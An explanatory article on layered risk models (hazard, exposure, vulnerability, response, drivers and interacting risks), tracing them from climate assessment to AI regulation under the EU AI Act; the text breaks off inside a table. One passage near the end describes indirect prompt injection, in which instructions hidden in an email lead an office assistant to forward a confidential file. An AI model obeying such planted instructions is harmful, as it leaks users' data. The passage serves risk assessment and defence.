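# Layered models of AI risk: determinants, drivers and risk types

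## What does a layered risk model separate?

A layered risk model divides a risk into four main components, called determinants (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response). The assessor breaks each determinant down into drivers, the particular things that raise or lower it, and finally considers how the risk interacts with other risks. Climate researchers set out the scheme in this form in 2021. From 2023, a group of European legal scholars and philosophers applied it to artificial intelligence, using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as their example. Researchers who estimate AI harms in numbers divide up risks in much the same way under other labels, with tools that come largely from nuclear safety and other engineering fields.

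### Likelihood, severity and the trouble with one score

Most risk analysis treats a risk as the possibility of harm, described by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Specialists have struggled to agree on much beyond that. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and suggested that authors each explain their own usage.

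Kaplan already had an answer of his own. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, began by separating risk from uncertainty. An heir who does not yet know whether a dead relative left $1 million or $2 million is uncertain but faces no risk, because no loss is in prospect. Where a loss is in prospect, they argued, a risk analysis has to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what follows? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list of such triplets:

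R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan's later talk gives a sample entry: a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01 per cent, that causes $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. The analyst doesn't have to combine these consequences into one figure.

A common definition of risk, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets beside the triplets, reduces it to a single number, such as euros or deaths per year, by multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. For example, a heatwave that strikes a city once a century and kills 10,000 people gets the same score as a milder hot spell that comes every summer and kills 100, since both average 100 deaths a year. Yet the yearly hot spell calls for routine care, while the rare heatwave calls for emergency plans that may sit unused for decades.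 Kaplan and Garrick preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence. They arranged the scenarios in order of damage and plotted, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. The multiplied score is only the average of this curve. They added that even one curve is not enough, because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies.

A grid can separate likelihood from severity. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register does this for threats from pandemics to cyber attacks, plotting impact on one axis and likelihood on the other, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites it as a model of semi-quantitative practice. But a grid doesn't show the reasons for a score, and two risks can land in the same cell for opposite reasons.

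Heat is a good example. In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) simulated past heatwaves in several American cities, including Detroit and Phoenix. They estimated the hourly temperature each resident would experience, indoors and outdoors, with the electricity grid working and with the power cut.

| | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
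| Outdoor temperature during the heatwave | 22–35 °C | 32–45 °C |
| Homes with central air conditioning | 53% | 99% |
| Residents in poverty | 38% | 23% |
| Average temperature experienced, power on | 25.3 °C | 26.3 °C |
| Average temperature experienced, power off | 26.9 °C | 32.7 °C |

Phoenix is about ten degrees hotter than Detroit outdoors, but when the power is on, its average resident experiences a temperature only one degree higher. An official who scored the two cities on that figure would rank them nearly equal. But Detroit has fairly mild heat and many homes with little protection from it, while Phoenix has extreme heat that air conditioning keeps out. Detroit would benefit from more air conditioning, whereas Phoenix already has it almost everywhere and most needs a reliable power grid.

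Two AI deployments can have the same risk score but need opposite changes. A model that gives real help with making a nerve agent, but is open only to a few vetted chemists, might score the same as a weak medical chatbot that tells thousands of patients the wrong dose. Making the chemists' model less capable would lower its risk, while the chatbot needs to become more capable.

### The four determinants

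The version of the layered model now used for AI comes from *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021). The heatwave in France in August 2003 shows how its parts fit together. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality from unprecedented extreme heat events* (Callahan, Trok and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the heatwave caused about 15,900 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the place and season.

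**Hazard** is a potential source of harm. In France it was the heat, which peaked on 12 August at a daily average of 28.6 °C across the country. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat and to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*, though the risk is large for the first and small for the second. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) advised authors working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, not to report a worse hazard as a worse risk. For example, an author who has studied only how often floods occur should not write that "flood risk" has risen, because better defences may have reduced the damage.

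**Exposure** is the people, assets or values that the hazard can reach. The IPCC's glossary includes livelihoods, ecosystems, infrastructure and cultural assets as well as people, provided they are in places where they could be harmed. A Parisian who spent that August in Norway was not exposed to the French heat. The same weather over an empty desert would have been a hazard but posed almost no risk to anyone.

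**Vulnerability** is whatever makes the exposed people or assets more likely to suffer harm, or to suffer it severely. Many of the dead in 2003 had lived in small, poorly ventilated flats directly under zinc roofs, which trapped the heat day after day. The outdoor temperature was the same for their neighbours on lower floors. Drawing the borders between categories takes some judgement. One assessor might count the zinc roof as part of the hazard because it makes the room hotter, and another might count it as vulnerability because it is part of the resident's circumstances. Either choice works if the assessor applies it consistently and does not count the roof twice.

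**Response** covers the measures people take about the risk. Doing nothing also counts, and so does a measure taken for an unrelated purpose. After 2003 France put air conditioning into nursing homes and other vulnerable places, and drew up heat plans that include visits to isolated people in hot weather. Simpson and colleagues count response as a separate determinant because it can raise or lower the risk. An air conditioner moves heat from a bedroom into the street, which makes the night a little hotter for neighbours without one. Responses to the same hazard can also differ a good deal in their effects. French researchers simulated a heatwave in Paris like that of 2003 and found that a package of urban greening, insulation, reflective roofs and moderate use of air conditioning lowered night temperatures by up to 4.2 °C compared with air conditioning alone, according to CNRS's *Heatwaves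 in Paris. Can we cope without air conditioning?* (2020).

Callahan and colleagues' projections show why the determinants need separate entries, since the hazard can grow while the risk shrinks. They estimated how many people the weather of August 2003 would kill in France in a year when the global average temperature was 2 °C above its preindustrial level, compared with about 0.8 °C in 2003. If the French were still as sensitive to heat as they were before 2003, the hotter event would kill about 39,700 people. With the lower sensitivity of 2004 to 2019, it would kill about 8,200, a little over half of the roughly 15,000 deaths that the same model estimates for 2003.

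### Drivers and neighbouring risks

The next layer divides each determinant into drivers, which are its individual components. "Vulnerability" is too broad for a city to act on, but the city can address a specific driver, for example by insulating roofs. For deaths from heat, Simpson and colleagues name temperature as a driver within hazard and income as a driver within vulnerability. In Paris, the drivers would also include warm nights, age, living alone and zinc roofs.

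Drivers also interact. Callahan and colleagues estimate that before 2003, compared with two days at 20 °C, a 30 °C day raised deaths in an average French region by 76 per cent if it followed a 20 °C day and by 136 per cent if it followed another 30 °C day. Simpson and colleagues call this a compounding interaction, where one driver changes the effect of another. An interaction is aggregate when independent drivers add up, and cascading when one event or risk sets off others.

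The outermost layer consists of other risks, each with its own hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A power cut, for example, has its own causes and repair crews and can happen on a cool day, but during a heatwave it also shuts off the cooling. Stone and colleagues simulated two days of complete blackout followed by three days in which power gradually returned. The estimated rate of heat deaths more than doubled in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, and more than half of Phoenix's population would have needed medical attention. An assessment of heat risk that assumed the power would stay on would leave out this additional harm.

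The same scheme applies to a chatbot. Its hazard drivers include biased training data and the model's opacity. The people exposed include its users and those whose private data or copyrighted work went into training, and vulnerability drivers include youth, poverty and poor schooling. Responses include human oversight and data-quality standards. A related risk is that nobody is clearly liable when the chatbot does damage.

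Simpson and colleagues use the term "interacting risks", while the European scholars who applied the scheme to AI call a neighbouring risk of this kind a "risk type". Writers on AI also use "risk type" for a category of harm that AI might cause, such as cyber attacks or the making of biological weapons. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, avoid the ambiguity by calling those categories "risk domains". The two meanings can overlap, since a cyber attack that AI makes easier might also cause the power cut.

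### Risk before and after safeguards

An assessor who has listed the responses can state both the intrinsic risk, which is the risk before safeguards, and the net risk, which remains once they are in place. Kaplan and Garrick expressed the relation roughly as risk = hazard / safeguards. The formula, which is not meant for calculation, shows that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Kaplan and Garrick counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

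Callahan and colleagues' model estimates 14,957 deaths in France from the weather of August 2003, given the population's sensitivity to heat at the time. With the sensitivity of 2004 to 2019, the same weather gives 3,936 deaths, about 74 per cent fewer. The two figures may not correspond to intrinsic and net risk, because the heat plans may not account for the whole fall.

That reading goes further than the evidence. France already had hospitals, fans and family doctors before 2003, so "before safeguards" is meaningful only if the assessor specifies which safeguards. The gap between predicted and actual deaths may also partly reflect changes that no planner ordered. Pascal, Le Tertre and Saoudi (2012), in *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities during summer 2006*, studied the next big heatwave, in which about 2,100 people died where a national model based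 on pre-2003 conditions had predicted 6,452. They compared days when officials had activated the heat plan with other days in nine cities. Deaths were 3.3 per cent lower on the activated days, with an uncertainty range from 10.3 per cent lower to 4.4 per cent higher, so the plan may have had no measurable effect on those days. Their data on what each city did were poor, and the plan may have worked more slowly, by making people more careful. It is much easier to show that net risk has fallen than to identify which response reduced it.

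A chatbot's intrinsic risk is the risk from the model without its filters and human oversight, and its net risk is the risk from the product as the public uses it. The IPCC calls net risk "residual risk", but Reisinger and colleagues warn that some of the finance literature uses that term for harms to which nobody can assign a probability.

Models that divide risk in these ways produce one of two kinds of output. Some assign a legal category that determines which duties apply, such as the unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk of the European Union's AI Act. Others estimate a quantity of harm. Murray and colleagues, for example, multiply how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs its full course and the damage it then does, to produce statements of the form "an X per cent chance of more than $Y in cyber damage a year".

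## Why did climate researchers add drivers and risk types?

In the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, IPCC authors concentrated on vulnerability rather than risk. They treated vulnerability as the result of an analysis of how much the climate would change in a place, how sensitive the place was to the change, and how well its people could adapt. Researchers who studied floods, earthquakes and other disasters had for decades described risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, with vulnerability as one of several causes. Higuera Roa, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities in climate risk assessment*, trace the IPCC's adoption of this approach to a 2012 special report on extreme events, which fed into the Fifth Assessment Report of 2014.

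In *Determinants of Risk*, a chapter of that special report, Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) explained why exposure and vulnerability should be treated separately. A family on a floodplain is exposed to floods, but it may not be vulnerable to them if it has the means to alter its house and habits. They also objected to calling the elderly, children or women "vulnerable" without naming the danger, since a population can be vulnerable to hurricanes but not to landslides. They found that losses in the rarest and most violent events depend mostly on the event's intensity and on who is in its way, while vulnerability matters more in milder, more frequent events.

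Field, Barros and colleagues (2014), in *Summary for Policymakers*, called the focus on risk new to the IPCC's work on climate impacts. They mentioned the familiar formula of probability multiplied by impacts, and added that risk results from the interaction of vulnerability, exposure and hazard, but gave no equation for combining the three. Their diagram placed adaptation and mitigation (cuts in greenhouse gas emissions) outside the risk, among the social and economic processes that alter those three components.

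That arrangement makes it hard to describe a measure that does harm. Cardona and colleagues had already given the example of a dike that protects a town from floods but encourages more people to settle behind it, which may raise the risk in the long run. In 2020 Reisinger and colleagues explained a wider definition, under which risks can arise from responses to climate change as well as from climate change itself. A response carries a risk if it might fail in its purpose or damage something else. (If the damage is certain, as with the extra electricity that air conditioners use, they call it a trade-off.) But they advised that hazard, exposure and vulnerability generally do not apply to response risks, because the climate may play no direct part in, say, legal liability or the failure of a technology. An assessor therefore generally could not break down the risk from a flood policy into determinants,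 as they could the risk from a flood.

The paper by Simpson and colleagues appeared the following year and combined both in one scheme. Six of its 22 authors, including Reisinger, had also worked on the 2020 guidance.

### What earlier assessments left out

Simpson and colleagues began by using text-analysis software to find the terms IPCC authors used for complicated risks in three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on oceans and ice. The IPCC's glossaries defined two such terms. "Compound risk" meant the interaction of hazards. "Emergent risk" meant risks that arise within a complex system, for example when people move away from a changing climate and the region that receives them becomes more vulnerable. Individual authors had chosen at least a dozen other terms, so readers could not easily tell whether chapters that used different words meant different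 things.

Terms in the wider literature were no more consistent, and included "amplified", "cascading", "interconnected", "interdependent" and "systemic" risks. The team searched this literature less thoroughly, reading the first seven pages of Google Scholar results and following the citations from there, and did not present the search as a systematic review. The results are enough to show that researchers lacked a shared vocabulary, but not how common each term was.

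Climate researchers found gaps in the research as well as confusion over terms. Most research on interactions concerned hazards, such as heavy rain that arrives together with a storm surge. Drivers of exposure and vulnerability interact as well. A low-paid worker may work outdoors, sleep in a badly ventilated room, spend a larger share of income on healthcare and lose relatively more from a missed day of work. Even a refined analysis of temperature and humidity leaves out these factors.

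Assessors also tended to leave out responses to climate change. A politician who plans for sea-level rise has to consider both the danger to houses on the shore and the chance that angry voters will reject the plan. An assessment that covers only the sea leaves out a reason the politician might do nothing. Responses can also do physical damage. When small-scale fishers in the Caribbean catch less in open water, they turn to shallow water and to methods that harm coral. Reefs reduce wave energy by 97 per cent on average, so this can leave the fishers' own coast more exposed to hurricanes.

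Finally, assessors usually assessed risks one at a time. In 2020, floods and tropical cyclones forced communities in the United States, India, Fiji and Bangladesh to evacuate while governments were telling people to stay at home or keep their distance because of Covid-19. A plan that worked well for storms could therefore spread the disease.

### Three categories and three kinds of interaction

The framework that Simpson and colleagues proposed has three categories, which differ in how much interaction the assessor takes into account.

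In category 1, the assessor considers a single driver for each determinant, including response. Someone assessing the food supply, for instance, would count a government's promotion of bioenergy crops to cut emissions as a response. Animals and plants that shift their range as temperatures rise are also responding. Many studies cover less than this. Several projections of dangerous heat, for example, include the number of people exposed but no driver for vulnerability or response.

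In category 2, the assessor considers several drivers within each determinant and how they interact, both within and across determinants. Category 3 adds related risks, which may share drivers with the one under assessment. For example, simultaneous harvest failures in several of the world's main grain regions threaten food supplies, the finances of agricultural insurers and civil peace.

The team replaced the dozen or so competing terms with three words for interactions. These words apply to both drivers and whole risks.

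| Interaction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Independent drivers or risks occur together and accumulate | An earthquake strikes an area that is also in drought |
| Compounding | One driver or risk changes the effect of another, or each changes the other | Heavy rain falls on soil that is already saturated, and the flood is worse |
| Cascading | One event or risk sets off others | Drought kills trees, the dead trees feed wildfires, and landslides follow the fires |

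"Compounding" sounds as if it must make risks worse, and *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021), a Carbon Brief guest post by the researchers who proposed the framework, described it as an increase in severity. In their paper, however, they chose the word because they regarded it as neutral. Two responses can interact in a helpful way. City trees, for instance, cool the streets and so reduce the energy that residents use on air conditioning. The paper's definition is the better one to use, because an assessor who assumes that every interaction adds harm will overstate some risks.

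### Why response is separate from vulnerability

Since its Third Assessment Report in 2001, the IPCC had counted adaptive capacity, meaning the ability to respond, as part of vulnerability, so many researchers included adaptation in vulnerability too. The University of Helsinki's *Response as a part of climate risk* describes studies that calculated "residual vulnerability", the vulnerability that remains after people have adapted. A critic could fairly ask why response should be a fourth determinant.

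Simpson and colleagues argue that listing response separately draws attention to particular actions, including inaction and actions that backfire. A response is something that somebody does or fails to do, so it differs from a population's capacity to adapt. Two coastal cities with equal wealth and equally good engineers have the same adaptive capacity, but if one builds a flood barrier while the other spends ten years arguing about it, they face different risks. Vulnerability is also a poor category for harm that one group's measures do to another. If a rich country's biofuel programme raises the price of grain abroad, the programme is not a characteristic of the families who can no longer afford to eat.

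As with the zinc roof, an assessor could count the same thing twice. An assessor who credits a city's flood warnings under response has to leave them out of the city's adaptive capacity, but the framework has no rule for separating the two.

### The European heatwave of 2018

Between May and August 2018, several parts of Europe suffered extreme heat and severe drought together. Simpson and colleagues first analysed the damage to transport as a category 1 assessment. The hazard was the heat, the vulnerability was the limited heat tolerance of railway lines, some of which buckled, and the exposure was how long the tracks spent in the heat. Under response, they listed the shipping restrictions that authorities imposed because rivers were low.

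The last entry, the restrictions on shipping, matters because boats are an alternative to trains. With shipping restricted, goods held up on the railway could not simply go by water. An assessor who looked only for measures aimed at the buckled rails would have missed these restrictions, which were imposed for other reasons.

Category 2 explains why the trains and the boats failed in the same summer. Drought was a second driver within hazard, and it affected both transport and energy because both depend on river water. Operators also had to shut down nuclear plants that lacked enough water for cooling. A category 1 assessment would lead a railway engineer to consider sturdier track, while a category 2 assessment gives a transport ministry a reason to check whether its fallback depends on the same weather as its trains.

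The wildfires in the Attica region of Greece, which killed more than 100 people, had more drivers. Strong winds, drought and heat together made the fires severe. An early spring had produced more vegetation, which drew moisture out of the soil faster than normal. Poor coordination of firefighting and evacuation also contributed, as did decisions about land use. Greek authorities could not control the wind that day, but people could influence several of the other drivers.

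Some interactions in 2018 reduced the harm. Crop yields fell by up to 50 per cent in parts of central and northern Europe, a loss researchers attribute more to drought than to heat. But southern Europe had more rain than usual and good growing conditions, which helped to prevent sharper rises in food prices.

Simpson and colleagues wrote these explanations after the event, when they already knew which rails had buckled and where the fires had been. The categories helped them arrange the facts. The case does not show whether an assessor in April 2018 would have picked out the same drivers from the hundreds of possible ones, which is a harder test.

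### Cape Town's drought

Category 2 still deals with one risk at a time. To show what the third category adds, Simpson and colleagues used Cape Town's 2015 to 2018 drought. Greenhouse gas emissions had made the weather that caused it about three times more likely. By early 2018 the city of four million was preparing for "Day Zero", when it might run out of water.

A category 1 assessment of the water supply could list only little rain, four million people who need water, few other sources, and a government that was slow to act. A category 2 assessment would add the different responses and how they affect one another. Wealthier residents, for example, were paying for private supplies that did not depend on the city. This seems helpful for the water supply alone, since every household that leaves the network takes less from the reservoirs.

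The assessment changes once it includes the risk to the city's finances. Cape Town earned money by selling water, and revenue fell as households left the network. The city also faced a loss of tourism income. Both losses threatened the governing administration's reputation. The budget problems made expensive remedies such as desalination and groundwater pumping riskier politically, and water extraction also carried ecological risks. Political risk was present from the start, because fear of the consequences of declaring a disaster had helped delay the response. No planning scenario from before the drought had included this combination of risks.

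Category 3 can also draw attention to measures that look modest until their wider effects are counted. Invasive plants use much of the water in Cape Town's catchments, and clearing them is the cheapest way to increase the supply. Clearing them also protects native species, reduces the danger of wildfire and creates jobs. Simpson and colleagues say the city's new water strategy includes ecosystem measures like this because interacting risks were considered. The strategy predates the publication of their framework, so the case supports considering risks together but does not test whether the three categories help people do so.

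### A way of organising, with no formula

The framework contains no equation, weights or thresholds. An assessor chooses a category, names the drivers, labels each interaction as aggregate, compounding or cascading, and revisits the assessment as knowledge improves. Simpson and colleagues point assessors to other methods for judging how large the consequences might be, including "what if" scenarios, stress tests and causal diagrams that experts draw together. Two teams could agree on every driver and interaction and still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable. Calculating the joint effect of drivers that depend on one another is a separate mathematical problem.

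Researchers can also misapply the labels. In the Cape Town case, the team writes that the loss of water revenue "aggregated" with the loss of tourism. By their own definition, aggregation involves independent risks, but the same drought caused both losses. The difference matters to a city treasurer because losses with a common cause usually arrive together, while independent losses only occasionally do.

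### What the IPCC adopted

The IPCC drew heavily on the paper for its Sixth Assessment Report. The 2022 volume on impacts reproduces one of the paper's diagrams, adapts another and uses the same three kinds of interaction. It describes climate risk as the result of interactions among hazards, exposure and vulnerability, "and also responses".

They did not go as far as Simpson and colleagues, however. Their diagram is a propeller with three blades, for hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and responses alter the blades. Higuera Roa and colleagues read the report as not adopting a fourth determinant but suggesting one as a perspective for future assessments. Some accounts of the framework overlook this distinction.

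In the propeller diagram, a new dike appears as a change in exposure. A lawsuit over the dike, or the debt a town took on to build it, fits none of the blades, and the IPCC treats risks related to litigation, regulation, competition and reputation separately, as response risk. Adding response as a fourth determinant lets an assessor classify the dike itself as a response and treat the lawsuit as a neighbouring risk with its own drivers. The scholars who later applied the scheme to AI used the version with four determinants.

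### Use since 2021

Higuera Roa and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on climate risk assessment, mostly about Europe, and found that researchers now commonly describe exposure and vulnerability as changing over time but rarely assess how vulnerability changes. Complexity and uncertainty remained the main practical obstacles. The review includes one sign of progress on responses. In the United Kingdom's third national climate risk assessment, assessors considered how well existing and planned adaptation would work before deciding how urgent each risk was. The review is partial because it covers papers only up to 2023 and leaves out those from before 2020 with fewer than 30 citations.

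Methods for including responses are still underdeveloped. The University of Helsinki researchers noted that some teams had simulated adaptation within their measures of vulnerability and others had compared adaptation scenarios qualitatively. Most of the techniques needed, however, had yet to be developed and tested. Tracing how each measure affects other sectors is also laborious. Desalination, for example, relieves a water shortage but uses a lot of energy, and power stations tend to need a lot of water.

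Simpson, who led the 2021 paper, returned to the subject with a new group in *Advances in complex climate change risk assessment for adaptation* (Simpson, Sparkes and colleagues, 2025). They still call a full accounting of climate risks "highly challenging", and their best examples are narrower than the framework. In Halmstad, on the Swedish coast, planners used a tool that maps the connections between infrastructure networks and simulates what happens when one part fails in a flood. It led them to prioritise protecting a wastewater plant and a power plant whose failure would disrupt much else, and to include public utilities that the municipality had previously overlooked. The tool covers cascades through infrastructure, which are one part of category 3, and it does not yet account for the depth or speed of the water.

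Insurers still mostly price cover one hazard at a time, according to the same article. Magnan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The value of structured expert judgment to help assess climate adaptation*, also describe adaptation policies and projects as short-sighted, poorly monitored and focused on single hazards.

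## How do the layers apply to AI systems?

Scholars applied the layered model to AI because they wanted to fix the European Union's AI Act. The Act, published in July 2024 after three years of negotiation, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. The scholars accepted that approach but objected to how the Act decides which category a system belongs in.

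### The AI Act's four categories

Lawyers usually describe four levels of risk, and *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives typical examples of each.

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, systems that manipulate vulnerable people | A ban |
| High risk | Medical diagnosis, biometric identification, control of critical infrastructure | Duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security |
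| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Few or no duties |

The last two names are a convention. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) points out that the Act itself labels only the first two levels.

The EU AI Act defines risk in the usual way, but its categories rest on an abstract assessment that the EU's legislators and the European Commission made in advance, rather than on a calculation for each system, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Classification depends on the purpose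 the provider intends, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains.

Sorting by field makes the law easier to administer, but it can treat similar risks differently. Zanotti and colleagues cite an example from Prainsack and Forgó. Software that counts as a medical device is high-risk however people use it, while a smartwatch that poses a similar danger may fall outside that category because it counts as a lifestyle gadget.

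Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, argued that how much a system threatens one value, such as privacy, and serves another, such as public safety, depends on circumstances, but fixed categories settle both in advance. The rules may then be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, and providers bear the cost of compliance in both cases.

Sorting by field works worst for general-purpose AI, which has no single field. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and the EU's Council and Parliament later added separate rules for them. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the law now regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that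 a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the layered model's terms, that test measures only the hazard.

The four categories apply again once a company turns the model into a product. The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including contracts and instructions, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects this to be difficult for companies that advertise their products for recruitment or legal research, since a clause in the terms of service may not be enough. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a customer who uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can also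 take on a provider's duties.

The draft closes an easy loophole, but it also supports part of the complaint. Two providers could sell chatbots with the same error rate to similar customers and fall into different categories because one wrote its documents more carefully. The Act is less rigid than the scholars feared in one respect, because it contains some exceptions for listed systems and leaves part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems).

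### A chatbot, determinant by determinant

Novelli and colleagues proposed classifying scenarios instead of fields, so that the same system could be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another. They used the climate framework because AI risk also depends on context and on many factors that affect one another. They had worked through the example of a language model specialised in dialogue in a shorter version of the proposal from 2023.

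Hazard drivers in AI may be technical or may arise from interaction between people and machines. Novelli and colleagues list the model's opacity, biased data, interaction with other devices, and mistakes in coding or supervision. For the dialogue model, they name opacity, the size of the training dataset, and poor or misused training data. A model is opaque when nobody, including its developer, can follow in detail how it reaches an answer. These drivers can compound. If the data misrepresent an ethnic group and engineers cannot see how the model uses them, the model may discriminate for a long time before anyone finds out why. Opacity can also set off a cascade by making a model unpredictable and therefore harder to control, which may then threaten security and privacy.

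This list mostly concerns how developers built the model and leaves out what the model enables a malicious user to do. Zanotti and colleagues call language models "multi-hazard systems" because the same model might misdiagnose an illness, lose an investor's money, write malware or produce disinformation. A complete list of hazard drivers would also include dangerous capabilities.

Exposure is the determinant that changes most between climate and AI. In the French heatwave, it meant people in hot places. For AI, Novelli and colleagues count values and rights as exposed, along with tangible things such as goods and the environment. For the dialogue model, the exposed values are copyright in the works used for training and the privacy of people whose data it was trained on. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, apply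 the same idea to software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. The exposed values there include equality, the right to a defence and the principle that courts punish people only for their own guilt.

A law that protects fundamental rights needs such entries, but the entry "privacy" is the same whether ten people or ten million could lose it. Other authors use "exposure" to mean the number of people at risk. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) suggests reading it as how often or how widely people use a language model. An assessor needs to know both what people could lose and how many could lose it, because a small harm to many people and a grave harm to a few call for different measures.

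Novelli and colleagues list ethnicity, gender, wealth, age and education as sources of vulnerability, which can make people more susceptible to discrimination or misinformation. They stress that these characteristics intersect. A retired man who reads the local language badly and cannot afford a lawyer may be much less able to contest an automated refusal of benefits than someone with only one of those disadvantages. Novelli and colleagues also count a lack of control bodies, procedures or policies as a source of vulnerability.

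Response covers safeguards on how companies develop, design and deploy AI, including older laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. For the dialogue model, the responses were standards for data quality, transparency, checks for bias, human oversight and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that attackers cannot easily extract personal information from the model. Differential privacy protects only one exposed value, privacy, and does not prevent other harms such as false answers. Careless use of it can also make a large model less useful, according to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*.

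Around these four determinants the group placed other risks, such as unclear liability, and the risks that regulation itself creates.

### Three components and a remedy for each

Zanotti and colleagues also borrowed from disaster research, but they used only hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They were more interested in finding where to intervene than in legal categories, and they chose examples that each have a different dominant component.

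Software that detects skin cancer poses a large hazard because a missed tumour can kill. A recommender system, which picks the videos or advertisements a user sees, does little harm to any one person, but its exposure is enormous because nearly everyone online uses one. Social robots in care homes and schools reach few people, and their mistakes are mostly awkward rather than dangerous. The concern is that the old people and children who talk to them are vulnerable.

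Different measures can address each component. To reduce the hazard of a language model, a developer can constrain its answers, or a regulator can keep it out of medical diagnosis. To reduce exposure, the developer can release the model to a limited group first. To address vulnerability, developers and regulators can prioritize protecting children and old people, who may be easier to deceive.

Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that a release small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal some harms, which appear only when a great many people use a system. In a second paper from the same year, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that all three components are hard to estimate for general-purpose AI. A gambler rolling a fair die knows the possible results and their probabilities, whereas a developer can foresee people tricking a model into writing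 malware but can't soundly estimate the probability before large-scale release. Chatbots have since been in wide use for several years, so the argument now applies more to new uses than to familiar ones.

The three-component scheme has no separate category for safeguards. A content filter counts as a smaller hazard, an age limit as lower exposure and an evacuation plan as lower vulnerability. This keeps the list of components short and makes it harder to count a safeguard twice. But assessors can't compare the risk before and after safeguards, and the scheme has no place for a safeguard that does harm.

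### The deployment as the unit of assessment

All these authors assess a model in a setting, yet much of the public discussion is about models on their own. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, who surveyed security weaknesses in language models, propose to assess each deployment, which they describe with six components:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model, and C is the software that assembles the text the model reads. D is the data the model can reach, T is its tools, A is the authority its owner has delegated to it, and H is human oversight and incident response. Two companies can use the same model and face very different risks.

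An attacker can hide instructions in an email, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. An office assistant that reads the inbox and can send mail may obey them and forward a confidential file, while a chatbot with no access to email never sees the message. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore give a public chatbot without tools a medium priority, and an email agent or a coding assistant with command-line access a high one. They think tools and authority often predict risk better than model size does. These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, but the email example shows how tools and authority can add risk.

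They express the risk of a deployment as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where E is exposure, F is the feasibility of an attack, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences (no longer data), and O is observability, meaning whether the organisation can reconstruct afterwards what happened. They don't specify f, so the formula serves as a checklist.

Their "exposure" also differs from the climate researchers' term, because it measures how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system, while the climate term covers what the hazard can reach. An assessor who entered their survey's exposure score under exposure in a layered model would be counting ways into the system instead of people who might be hurt. The checklist also has no separate item for how susceptible those people are, while the layered model does.

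Regulators have moved some way towards assessing deployments. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. Human oversight does not change a system's category, though in the layered model it would lower the net risk and perhaps the category too. The Commission's position avoids a circular rule, because the Act requires human oversight only once a system is classed as high-risk. If oversight took the system out of that category, the provider would no longer have to supply it.

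### One model in two products

In this invented example, two companies license the same language model. One sells it to schools as a homework helper for 14-year-olds. The other offers it as a health adviser to adults with long-term illnesses and lets it read each user's list of medicines. Each product has 50,000 users.

| Determinant and driver | Homework helper | Health adviser | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
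| Hazard: opacity | Nobody can trace how the model reached an answer | The same | Both: test the model widely before release |
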